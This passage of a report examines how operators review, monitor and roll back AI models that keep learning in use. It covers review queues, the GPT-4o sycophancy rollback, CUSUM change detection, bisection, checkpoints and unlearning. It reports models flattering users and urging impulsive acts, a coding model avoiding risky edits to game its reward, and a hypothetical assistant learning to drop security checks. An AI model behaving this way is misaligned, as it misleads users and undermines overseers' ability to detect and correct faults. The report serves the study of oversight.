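A reviewer might have caught the broken tool calls by reading sessions where the candidate failed. The slow fall in editing would have been harder to spot, since each checkpoint may have differed only slightly from the one before. Both repairs had to reach users through new checkpoints, which a mandatory review would have delayed too.

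### How a four-hour review becomes a twenty-hour delay

Suppose one candidate arrives every 5 hours on average and a review takes 4 hours on average. Although the reviewer is busy only 80% of the time, candidates wait 16 hours on average before their review starts.

The simplest model of such a queue is M/M/1. Candidates arrive at random moments, review times vary at random, and one reviewer takes the candidates in order. If ρ is the share of time she is busy, the average number of candidates in the queue, including the one under review, is

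ρ / (1 − ρ) = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4

A new candidate therefore has four ahead of it on average. Each review takes 4 hours, so the candidate waits 16 hours, and its own review brings the total to 20. By then four newer candidates have arrived on average, so the approved version is four versions behind the newest. The delay occurs because candidates that arrive close together have to queue, and the reviewer can't recover the hours she spent idle earlier.

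Small changes to the arrangement have large effects:

| Arrangement | Reviewer busy | Wait before review (hours) | Total delay (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, 4-hour reviews | 80% | 16.0 | 20.0 |
| One reviewer, 4.5-hour reviews | 90% | 40.5 | 45.0 |
| One reviewer, 2-hour reviews | 40% | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Two reviewers, 4-hour reviews | 40% each | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Batches of four, 4 hours per batch | 20% | 7.7 | 11.7 |
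| Batches of four, 16 hours per batch | 80% | 43.8 | 59.8 |
| Newest candidate only, 4-hour reviews | 59% | 1.0 | 5.0 |

A second reviewer cuts the total delay by three quarters. Halving the review time cuts it slightly more and adds nothing to wages, so a reviewer with a backlog will feel pressure to hurry. But hurrying raises β, which matters more to the company than a few hours' delay.

Batching helps only if reviewing four candidates together takes much less time than reviewing them one by one. This can be true for checkpoints, because each one usually includes the training that went into the earlier ones. The reviewer can even skip to the newest, so that about a quarter of candidates never get their own review. Skipping doesn't work for separate text rules, because dropping a candidate means losing its lesson. Batching also makes each approved change larger, so a rollback undoes more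 at once.

Moving an urgent repair to the front of the queue cuts its average wait from 16 hours to about 3, because it only has to wait for the current review to finish.

The example assumes that someone is reviewing day and night. The candidates need 19.2 hours of review a day, so one person working an eight-hour shift would fall nearly three candidates further behind every day. On the other hand, real training cycles are more regular than random arrivals. If candidates came exactly every 5 hours and each review took exactly 4, none would wait for a reviewer.

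The model also assumes that candidates keep arriving whatever the reviewer does. That fits memories and rules drawn from many separate sessions, but not Cursor's method, which needs data from each new version before it can produce the next. If training paused during reviews, no queue would form, but each new version would take 9 hours instead of 5.

### What happens when reviewers can't keep up

Software companies have already faced more changes than people can review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague traditionally reviews before it merges into the main code. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

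The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a human review with a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment.

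The company kept up by letting work bypass its human reviewers. The same could happen at an operator that requires sign-off for every model update. Its records might show short waits and sign-off on every update while the reviews got weaker.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These coarse measures miss undiscovered defects and code that has become harder to maintain. The company was also unusually well placed to adopt AI, because it didn't limit spending on tools and had many new code repositories.

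In one study, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging, after adjusting for author, month and size. They did not need more rounds of revision than other changes. However, a larger analysis by Zhong and colleagues, summarised in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), covered 278,790 review conversations and found 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code. Neither study found that AI-written code was quicker to review.

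Developers disagree about how to handle the review load. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) cites the company StrongDM, which tells its coding agents that humans must not review code, while other developers insist that people must keep the final decision to merge.

Code review is a better guide to approving stored rules than to approving new weights, because stored rules are also readable text. The finding most likely to apply to both is that reviewers can do only a limited amount of careful review, and requiring more approvals doesn't increase that amount.

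### Evidence on formal approval

DORA studied a heavier kind of approval, in which a senior manager or a change advisory board outside the team must agree to each change. Its 2019 research linked these approvals to slower delivery and found no evidence that they lowered the change fail rate, the share of changes that cause a failure in service. Slow approval led teams to release larger batches less often, and the data supported a link between those batches and more failures.

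The finding repeats one from the book *Accelerate* (2018), which Team Topologies' article *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes. The article also quotes an investigation in which change boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none in 2019. A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that the boards were useless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 90% of proposals if 90% were good.

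DORA's results are correlations, and organisations may add approvals because they already have trouble with their systems. The research also concerns approval boards far removed from the work, so it doesn't support removing human judgement altogether. DORA recommends peer review, in which a colleague who knows the code checks each change, along with automatic tests and extra scrutiny for risky changes.

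For model updates, this evidence favours small changes, automatic tests before human review, and reviewers who know the model. It counts against sending every update to a distant committee. It is weaker evidence on whether a skilled reviewer would reduce harmful updates, because a failed software change often causes an outage, while a model can become less cautious without any visible failure.

### Whether rivals make waiting too expensive

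Companies also have reason to avoid waiting because a competitor may not wait. The size of the disadvantage depends on whether training continues during review. Over 90 days, a company that releases a version every 5 hours makes 432 releases. A rival that keeps training while each version spends 20 hours in a queue makes about 428 and stays four versions behind. If the rival has to pause training for each review and needs 9 hours per version, it makes only 240, and the gap keeps growing. The number of releases doesn't measure quality, but a fixed lag is clearly a smaller disadvantage than a slower rate of learning.

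In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, the best-known recent case of a company giving up a safety commitment partly because of competition. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the commitment was part of an earlier policy, which also set out the safeguards the company would need at each level of AI capability. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said commitments by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

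Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues more broadly that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen, so the argument rests on a prediction. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in being free to continue.

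The new policy still allows for delay in some cases. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has a significant lead with a highly capable model and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It promises something similar for cases where all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own protections fall short of theirs. The later version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July, keeps an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

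Anthropic's decision is good evidence that competition affects what companies will promise. It is little evidence of how burdensome it would be to review individual updates, because a pause could delay a whole generation of models for months, while a review might delay one checkpoint for a day.

Skipping review lets through more bad releases, which waste users' time and take staff away from other work. In the CodeBot example, a company with no gate gets its good updates two days sooner but still does worse than one with a careful reviewer. If a harmful update lost only 20 hours instead of 200, the company with no gate would gain 7.0 hours per candidate and the careful one would gain 6.9, before subtracting the reviewer's time. The competitive argument is therefore strongest where mistakes do little harm.

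Requiring every competitor to carry out the same review removes much of the remaining disadvantage, since no company can get ahead by skipping it. Anthropic concludes that the best approach is probably for third parties to oversee all relevant developers, with similar standards across countries and some relief for smaller companies. The FDA already plays this role for makers of medical software in the US through its change control plans.

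Even if companies shared the same approval rule, users would wait longer for improvements and repairs. The rule would also be harder on companies that can't afford a second reviewer, and companies it didn't cover could still release updates without waiting.

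## How much harm is done before a bad update is found

Under either arrangement, a bad update sometimes goes live. The harm that builds up before the earlier version returns is roughly

harm before reversal = N × h × T

where N is the number of uses per day, h is the average added harm per use compared with the earlier version, and T is the time to reversal in days. Suppose the company's developers use CodeBot 2,000 times a day, and the bad certificate lesson costs them 0.03 hours (just under two minutes) of extra work per use on average. In the earlier example T was 78 hours, or 3.25 days, so the company loses 2,000 × 0.03 × 3.25 = 195 hours. That is close to the 200 hours assumed for L.

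T consists of noticing the problem, deciding what to do and reverting, and for CodeBot noticing took all but three of the 78 hours.

If a fault spreads over time, the operator has to add up the harm for each period separately. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes an error that sent some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, which made the answers worse. The error affected about 0.8% of requests from 5 August until 29 August, when a routine change began to spread it. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. If traffic was steady, the error did about as much harm in the first 24 days as it would have done in 29 hours at the peak rate, or in 4.6 hours if it had affected every request.

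### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

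OpenAI's automatic tests had generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the good results against the concerns of a few testers and launched the update.

According to OpenAI, its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. But three employees told the New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal chat channel to discuss the problem before the launch (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*).

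The dates come from OpenAI's account, with some details from The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout is complete |
| By Saturday 26 April | Chief executive Sam Altman concedes that the model "glazes too much" (flatters users) and promises a fix |
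| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is unacceptable and, late that night, changes the system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users have the earlier version back, and paying users are due to get it later that day |

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. Changing it was quick, and OpenAI says the change removed much of the harm. The new prompt lowered h in the formula while the rollback was still under way. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

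T was therefore about four days, measured from the end of the rollout, and reverting took roughly a quarter of that time. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Even if each person used it on only one day a week, that is about 71 million people a day, or 285 million person-days of use over the four days. OpenAI published no estimate of the average harm per use, so we can't calculate the total harm.

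OpenAI's staff, rather than the model itself, designed and trained this update, but it is still useful evidence because a model that learns from its users' approval could drift the same way. The rollback worked, removing the new version within about a day of starting. The approval step failed, even though hands-on testers had noticed something wrong. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when test results look good.

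### How long other faults stayed live

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three changes from spring 2026 that made its coding assistant worse. The first lowered the model's default amount of reasoning to make it faster. The second was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it at every later turn, so the assistant lost its record of why it had made its edits. The third added an instruction to keep the model's text very short.

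| Fault | Took effect | Reverted or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | 25 April 2025 | 29 April 2025 | 4 |
| Claude requests sent to wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 30 |
| Claude producing stray characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 |
| Claude Code reasoning less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
| Claude Code losing its reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
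| Claude Code instruction to be brief | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

Anthropic first deployed a fix for the server error on 4 September, but the fix took another 12 days to reach its whole platform. None of the six changes came from a model that was learning in use. They also include only faults that companies found and chose to publish, so we can't infer from them how long a typical fault lasts.

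Both of Anthropic's reports describe problems that the company was slow to notice, for much the same reason. The first complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback, and Anthropic's own tests didn't pick up the problems. In 2025 the company missed the faults even though it was already giving new versions to small groups of users first. One reason was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so its test scores hardly moved. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read.

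### Telling a real change from bad luck

Statisticians call this problem sequential change detection and have studied it for decades. A monitor checks observations as they arrive and raises an alarm when there is enough evidence of a change. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that operators should run such alarms on deployed language models. The observations could be users' corrections, unsafe answers or refusals, and an alarm could lead to an audit, a human review or the suspension of a feature.

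A standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. E. S. Page proposed it in 1954, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts. The monitor keeps a running total of evidence, W, which starts at zero. After observation xₙ the new total is

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ln[f₁(xₙ) / f₀(xₙ)])

where f₀(x) is the probability of seeing x when the system is healthy and f₁(x) the probability when it is faulty. Observations that are more likely under the fault push the total up, and the others push it down, though never below zero. The monitor raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b.

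Suppose 1% of uses normally lead to a complaint, and the operator wants to detect a rise to 1.5%. Each complaint adds ln(1.5/1), or about 0.405, to W, and each use without a complaint subtracts about 0.005. At the normal rate, the subtractions outweigh the additions on average, so W stays near zero, but at the higher rate W tends to climb.

The threshold is the amount of evidence the operator requires before an alarm. In *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) simulate data whose average rises slightly at observation 500. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM raised the alarm 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would have caught the change sooner, but it would also have caused a false alarm at observation 112.

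For rare false alarms, the expected delay is approximately

delay ≈ ln(γ) / D

Here γ is the average number of observations between false alarms. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount of evidence that each observation adds once the fault is present. For a complaint rate that rises from p₀ to p₁,

D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]

If γ is one million, ln(γ) is about 13.8. The table shows the delay for three increases from a normal rate of 1%, with the monitor tuned to each increase.

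| Complaint rate after the update | D | Uses before the alarm | Extra complaints by then | Delay at 1,000 uses a day | Delay at 1 million uses a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 0.0039 | 3,500 | 35 | 3.5 days | 5 minutes |
| 1.5% | 0.0011 | 12,600 | 63 | 12.6 days | 18 minutes |
| 1.1% | 0.00005 | 280,000 | 280 | 280 days | 6.7 hours |

The rise to 1.1% is a fifth of the size of the rise to 1.5%, but it takes 22 times as long to detect, because D is roughly proportional to the square of the rise. The smaller fault therefore causes 280 extra complaints before the alarm, compared with 63 for the larger one. If every complaint represents the same amount of harm, a mild fault does more harm before it is detected than a severe one.

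The number of extra complaints before the alarm doesn't depend on traffic, because more traffic speeds up the harm and the collection of evidence equally. But the number that arrive while the operator decides and reverts does grow with traffic. If those steps take three hours on a service with a million uses a day, a rise in the complaint rate from 1% to 1.5% produces another 625 complaints, ten times as many as before the alarm. A large operator therefore gains a lot from a fast rollback when the fault is obvious, while a small one spends most of T waiting for evidence.

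A γ of one million would give the large service a false alarm every day. Raising γ to one billion makes false alarms a thousand times rarer and lengthens the detection delay by only half, to about 18,900 uses for the rise to 1.5%.

These delays are close to the best that any method can achieve, and they assume that the operator knows both rates and that the observations are independent. Real complaints come in clusters, for example when a screenshot spreads on social media. Choosing the wrong f₁ can also make detection much slower. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applied CUSUM within single answers to detect when a model starts making things up. The theoretical minimum delay was 1.3 tokens, but a version of CUSUM that assumed a simple bell-curve distribution for its 33 measurements took 41 tokens.

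### Harms too rare to show up in tests

If a harm occurs once in 100,000 uses, the chance of not seeing it in n uses is (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ. That falls to 5% when n is about 300,000, so an operator needs that many uses for a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once. A test with 1,000 questions has a 1% chance of revealing it. If only one affected user in ten reports the problem, the operator needs about three million uses.

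One report of a fault doesn't prove that the update caused it, because the earlier version may have had the same fault. But when a single case would be a disaster, waiting for enough cases to be sure is unacceptable.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. They propose a way to estimate rare harms before they occur. A model that refuses a dangerous request nearly every time still has a small probability of answering it, and the researchers measure this probability for each test query. The highest probability tends to grow predictably with the number of queries, so they fit a line (on a transformed scale) to the ten riskiest queries and extend it to a much larger number of queries.

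One set of forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information used 900 queries to predict the highest risk among 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. This is accurate enough to warn of a large increase in risk but too rough to detect a small one. The method also depends on the test queries resembling what users will ask, and it can only forecast a behaviour that someone thought to measure.

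### Delayed harms and harms that users like

Some harm appears long after the use that caused it. If attackers take 30 days to find the payment server that CodeBot left open, the company accumulates 30 days of unsafe code before its first warning, however good its monitoring is. An operator that releases a version every five hours would have released 144 newer versions by then. A short trial on a few users can't reveal this kind of harm.

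Psychological harm from chatbots can build up in this way. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March 2025, a month before the sycophantic update, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. At the time, the company's investigators were looking for things like fraud and foreign influence operations, not signs of distress in conversations. The newspaper found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Three of those people died. The newspaper doesn't tie these cases to a particular update, which also illustrates how hard delayed harm is to trace.

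Other harms escape notice because users like the answers that cause them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some used a chatbot that endorsed what they had done, and the rest used one that didn't. People with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

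The experiment measured what people said they intended straight after the conversation, so it doesn't establish how they later behaved, but it explains why OpenAI's A/B test gave the wrong answer. When users like a harmful change, complaints fall, and a CUSUM monitor set to detect a rise in complaints won't flag the change, however long it runs. More data of the same kind only makes the operator more confident in the wrong conclusion. The monitor needs a measure that doesn't depend on users' approval, such as a panel's judgement of whether the advice was sound. Cursor, for example, tracked how often its model edited code and found that the model was avoiding risky edits, which the reward didn't show.

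### Slow drift

A system that keeps learning can also get worse in steps too small to notice. Suppose a service has a million uses a day and releases a version every five hours, so each version gets about 208,000 uses. The complaint rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each release. A monitor that compares each version with the one before takes about 280,000 uses to detect the first increase, so the next release usually arrives before the alarm. After five releases the rate is 1.5%. A monitor that still compared each version with the original 1% would detect that increase in about 12,600 uses, or 18 minutes.

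Feng and colleagues found this weakness in approval rules that compare each candidate only with the current version. A fixed baseline also has a drawback, because users and their requests change. If a service attracts many beginners, complaints may rise even though the model has not got worse. Xie points to research suggesting that fixed baselines may be inadequate for systems that learn. An operator can partly solve this problem by running the original and current versions on the same recent requests, so that the change in users affects both.

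OpenAI's baseline had also drifted before the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rollback restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, which Altman had also described as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because it was better at maths, science and coding than older versions. The April update was noticeably more sycophantic than GG, and undoing it removed that increase but not the earlier drift. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less likely to validate users. Counting from late March, users had an overly flattering model for more than four months.

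### Finding the update responsible

When an alarm sounds, the fault may have come from any of the recent updates. If the operator has saved a version after each one, it can find the culprit by bisection, which means repeatedly testing the version in the middle and discarding half of the suspects. With 20 updates, of which number 12 is the bad one, the search goes like this:

| Version tested | Result | Remaining suspects |
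|---|---|---|
| After update 10 | Healthy | 11 to 20 |
| After update 15 | Faulty | 11 to 15 |
| After update 13 | Faulty | 11 to 13 |
| After update 12 | Faulty | 11 and 12 |
| After update 11 | Healthy | 12 |

Finding the bad update takes at most five tests among 20 updates, and at most eight among 144. But each test has to be reliable. If each is right 95% of the time, all five are right only 77% of the time. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 uses, each test would take about 300,000 trials.

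Bisection also assumes that one update introduced the fault and that every later version has it. Suppose the harm appears only when updates 4 and 17 are both present. The search ends at 17, where the fault first appears, and the operator doesn't learn that 4 is involved. Both updates look harmless when tested alone. Testing every pair among 20 updates would take 190 tests and would still miss a fault that needs three or more updates.

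OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes to GPT-4o had each looked beneficial on their own, but together weakened the main training reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The instruction to be brief in Claude Code also caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt. Anthropic found this by removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of tests than it had used before the release. One of these tests showed a 3% drop.

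An update can also hide an older fault. In December 2024 Anthropic added a workaround for a bug in how Claude chose its next word, and the workaround happened to mask a deeper bug. In August 2025 engineers believed they had fixed the cause of the first bug and removed the workaround, which exposed the deeper one. Bisection would have led them to the August change, although the bug was older.

With software, engineers can also read the suspect changes. Human and automated reviewers missed the lost-reasoning bug before release. After the Claude Code faults, Anthropic asked two of its models to review the code that had introduced it. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 didn't. An operator can inspect stored rules in the same way, and can remove any one of them to see whether the fault goes away. When updates are merged into the weights, the operator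 can usually test only the versions it saved, in the order it made them.

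## Restoring an earlier version of the model

Once the operator knows which update caused the harm, it can restore the weights from before that update. This changes the model's current behavior, but the model will soon start learning again, and what it learns next depends on more than its weights.

### What a saved version must contain

CodeBot's answers depend on its weights, any adapters attached to them, the system prompt and the stored memories. Its future learning also depends on the reward model (a second model that scores answers during training), the data queued for training, and the state of the optimiser (the part of the training program that decides how far to move each weight).

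| Item | What happens if the operator restores everything else but not this |
|---|---|
| Weights | The fault stays |
| Adapters | The old weights run with an adapter trained for the new ones |
| System prompt | The old model follows instructions written for the new one |
| Stored memories | The old model reads notes that the faulty version wrote |
| Optimiser state | The next few training steps still lean in the old direction |
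| Reward model | Training may go on rewarding the fault |
| Data queue | The model studies the same harmful examples again |

Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight, so a full save holds three numbers per weight instead of one. The first average tracks the direction training has recently pushed the weight. With the usual settings it keeps 90% of its old value at each step, so about 35% of that value remains after 10 steps and 0.5% after 50. The second average controls step size and fades more slowly. Because both averages fade, a leftover optimiser state is usually a smaller problem than a leftover queue or reward.

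Repeating past training exactly also requires the order of the data, the random seeds, the learning rate at each step, and the same software and hardware, according to *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025). With these on record, Abdullah X restarted the training of a model with 2.8 billion weights from a checkpoint and reproduced the weights bit for bit. The tests used a single graphics processor, and training runs spread over thousands of processors are harder to repeat exactly.

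### How a restored model learns the fault again

If the operator restores everything perfectly and then trains on the same data, the training will produce the same faulty model.

Suppose the operator restores the version of CodeBot from before it learned to leave out the certificate check, but doesn't clear the training queue. The queue still holds four days of edits in which developers deleted the check on the test server. CodeBot trains on them in the next round and learns to leave out the check again. On a five-hour schedule, the fault could be back in service the same day.

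To keep the restored model from relearning the fault, the operator has to pause training before reverting, set the queue aside and find the examples that teach the fault. It also has to change whatever made those examples look good. The developers will keep deleting the check on the test server, so the queue will soon fill with the same kind of examples unless the training program records which server each edit was for. Cursor would also have had to correct the causes of its two reward faults, because an older Composer trained on the unchanged reward would have had the same incentive to make broken tool calls.

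OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless fault that survived in this way. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the increase to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, the reward favoured answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

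The habit spread beyond the personality. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without the Nerdy prompt, and answers containing the words ended up in the training data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction against using the words to its coding product, Codex.

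These were successive releases, and OpenAI never rolled any of them back for this reason. Still, the case shows that training data can carry a fault into later models after the feature that caused it is gone. A search for "goblin" finds most of the affected examples, but no such search would find every answer that flatters the user.

### The updates that came after the bad one

Suppose CodeBot gets an update every five hours and the operator finds a fault 96 hours after the faulty update went live. By then, 19 more updates have gone live. Restoring the checkpoint from just before the faulty update removes that update and the 19 that followed.

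Whether reverting is worth it depends on how much the later updates help. Suppose each of the 19 saves the developers half an hour a day, or 9.5 hours in total. The certificate fault wastes 60 hours a day over 2,000 uses, so the company should revert at once. If the fault wasted less than about 17 seconds per use, reverting would lose more time each day than it saved. The company might then keep the faulty version running while it prepared a narrower repair, unless the fault was dangerous in a way that lost hours don't measure.

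The operator can't simply reapply the 19 updates to the old checkpoint. Each update started from weights that already contained the fault and was trained on data from people using a faulty version. Cursor needs suggestions from the current model to calculate each training step, and none of the data from those four days comes from the restored model.

A standard correction is to weight each recorded action by

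w = q₀(a | s) / q₁(a | s)

where q₀ is the chance that the restored model would take action a in situation s, and q₁ is the chance for the faulty model that actually took it. If the faulty model omits the check 40% of the time and the restored model does so 2% of the time, each recorded omission counts for 0.05 of an example. Actions that the restored model prefers count for more than one.

The correction quickly becomes unreliable as sessions get longer, because a session's weight is the product of the ratios for each action. Over 20 actions, a ratio of 1.2 per action gives a weight of 38, while a ratio of 0.8 gives 0.01, so a few sessions can dominate the result.

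Some of the data, such as code that developers wrote entirely by themselves, is still useful without correction. To replace the rest, the operator has to collect new data from use of the restored model. At the old pace, replacing the 19 updates takes another 95 hours.

### Removing a single adapter

An operator that keeps each update in a separate adapter may be able to avoid this loss. Konduru (2026) points out in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* that such an operator doesn't even need a saved copy of the core weights, since training never changes them. If training had changed them and nobody had saved the old values, there would be no general way to recover them from the new ones.

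Konduru scores a reversal by its recoverability factor:

RF = 1 − D(original ‖ restored) / D(original ‖ updated)

D is the KL divergence between the two models' outputs, averaged over test inputs. If an update moves the model 0.5 bits away from the original and the reversal leaves it 0.1 bits away, the reversal has removed 80% of the divergence, so RF is 0.8. In Konduru's experiments, unloading an adapter restored the original to within rounding error, while models with altered weights still differed from it after a reset. Restoring a saved checkpoint would also give an RF of 1, so the result matters mainly for operators who alter weights without saving the originals.

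Removing one adapter from the middle of a series is more complicated, because later adapters learned to work with it in place. For example, if a model's only weight starts at 4 and should be 10, the first adapter might add 3 and the second would then learn to add the remaining 3. Removing the first adapter would leave the weight at 7, but if the first had never existed, the second would have learned to add 6. The operator therefore has to retest the later adapters after removing an earlier one, and may have to retrain them.

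Adapters also don't help if all the updates go into the same one, because unloading it would discard every earlier update along with the 20 recent ones.

### Retraining without the bad data

A more thorough remedy is to repeat the later training without the bad examples. The operator identifies those examples, finds the first training step that used one, restores the last checkpoint before that step, and reruns the training from there.

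Abdullah X replaces each deleted example with a blank that has no effect on the weights, so that everything else keeps its place in the schedule. In one test, 400 of 4,000 examples were deleted from the training of a version of Llama with about 1.5 billion weights. The result matched, bit for bit, a separate training run in which those examples had no effect. The method works only if the operator recorded the original run in enough detail and kept a checkpoint from before the first bad example.

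How much training the operator must repeat depends on where the bad examples are. If m of them lie at random points in a training run, the first comes on average 1/(m + 1) of the way through. With one bad example, the operator can expect to skip half of the run, with nine a tenth, and with 99 only a hundredth. Abdullah X likewise finds that deletions confined to the end of a run can require little retraining, while scattered ones require repeating nearly all of it. The certificate lesson came from many edits over several days, so most of the training since the first of them would have to run again.

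Operators can organise training in advance to limit how much has to be redone. Under SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), the operator divides the data into shards and each shard into slices, trains one model per shard, saves a checkpoint after every slice, and combines the models' answers. With ten shards of ten slices each, removing one bad example from the seventh slice of a shard means retraining on four slices out of 100. But 20 bad examples spread at random would affect about nine of the ten shards. Each model also learns from only a tenth of the data, and the operator has to run all ten to produce an answer. A newer system called S3T, as Abdullah X describes it, isolates data in small components trained one after another, which suits adapters better.

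Retraining can't fully undo a fault in a model that learns from its users, even if it otherwise repeats the original training exactly. Leaving out the edits that deleted the check doesn't change the other records from those four days, which still contain people's responses to a faulty assistant. Retraining therefore works better for lessons from documents or developers' own code than for lessons from live rewards.

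### Whether unlearned behaviour comes back

Approximate unlearning avoids repeating the training. The operator keeps the current weights, including the 19 later updates, and trains a little further to suppress the unwanted behaviour. One simple method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step on the bad examples, so the model becomes less likely to produce them.

Unlearning often leaves the targeted knowledge in the model's weights. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, concludes that methods based on gradient ascent tend to suppress knowledge without erasing it. In one attack it describes, adding specially chosen text to the prompt recovered 54% of the supposedly forgotten material.

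A model that keeps learning can regain deleted knowledge without an attacker's involvement. *BLUR* (2025) describes models that had unlearned dangerous biology from research articles and regained some of it after further training on harmless general text. They regained more when the new data overlapped more with the deleted data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also finds that unlearned models tend to recover deleted content this way, and identifies syntax as a hidden cause. A model retrained without the deleted data would ideally have nothing to recover.

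A model can quickly relearn what it was trained to forget. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested three unlearning methods on a model with 7 billion weights. After 200 steps of further training, or 1,600 examples, the model had regained nearly all of its performance on questions about dangerous biology. The paper's own method, K-FADE, resisted relearning better when the further training used Wikipedia text, but training on related documents still reversed the unlearning.

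Some newer unlearning methods withstand further training better. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that a model answered only 3% of the deleted questions correctly after further training on other data. In a harder test, the researchers retrained the model on two of five deleted topics. Its accuracy on the other three was 5% after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests that unlearning is usually fragile because most methods change the strongest patterns in a model's internal activity, which further training easily restores. A method aimed at the weaker patterns lost less of its effect.

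Leaving the bad data in the queue is still unsafe. *BLADE* (2026) retrained models from two of the newer methods on the deleted data itself, and a single pass weakened both.

An operator can apply the unlearning step again after every update, which is an advantage over the defenders in these experiments, who usually have to assume that someone else now controls the model. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning* found that adding the same stored change to the weights lowered performance on the dangerous questions again, even in models trained directly on the deleted material. The operator would still need to test each new version, as with any other candidate.

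Most of these studies looked at deleting facts or dangerous knowledge. They don't show whether a habit, such as omitting a security check, would be easier or harder to remove.

| Remedy | What the operator must have kept | What happens to the 19 later updates | How completely it removes the bad update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to a checkpoint | The full earlier state | All lost | Completely |
| Remove one adapter | A separate adapter for each update | Kept, but need retesting | Completely only if no later adapter built on it |
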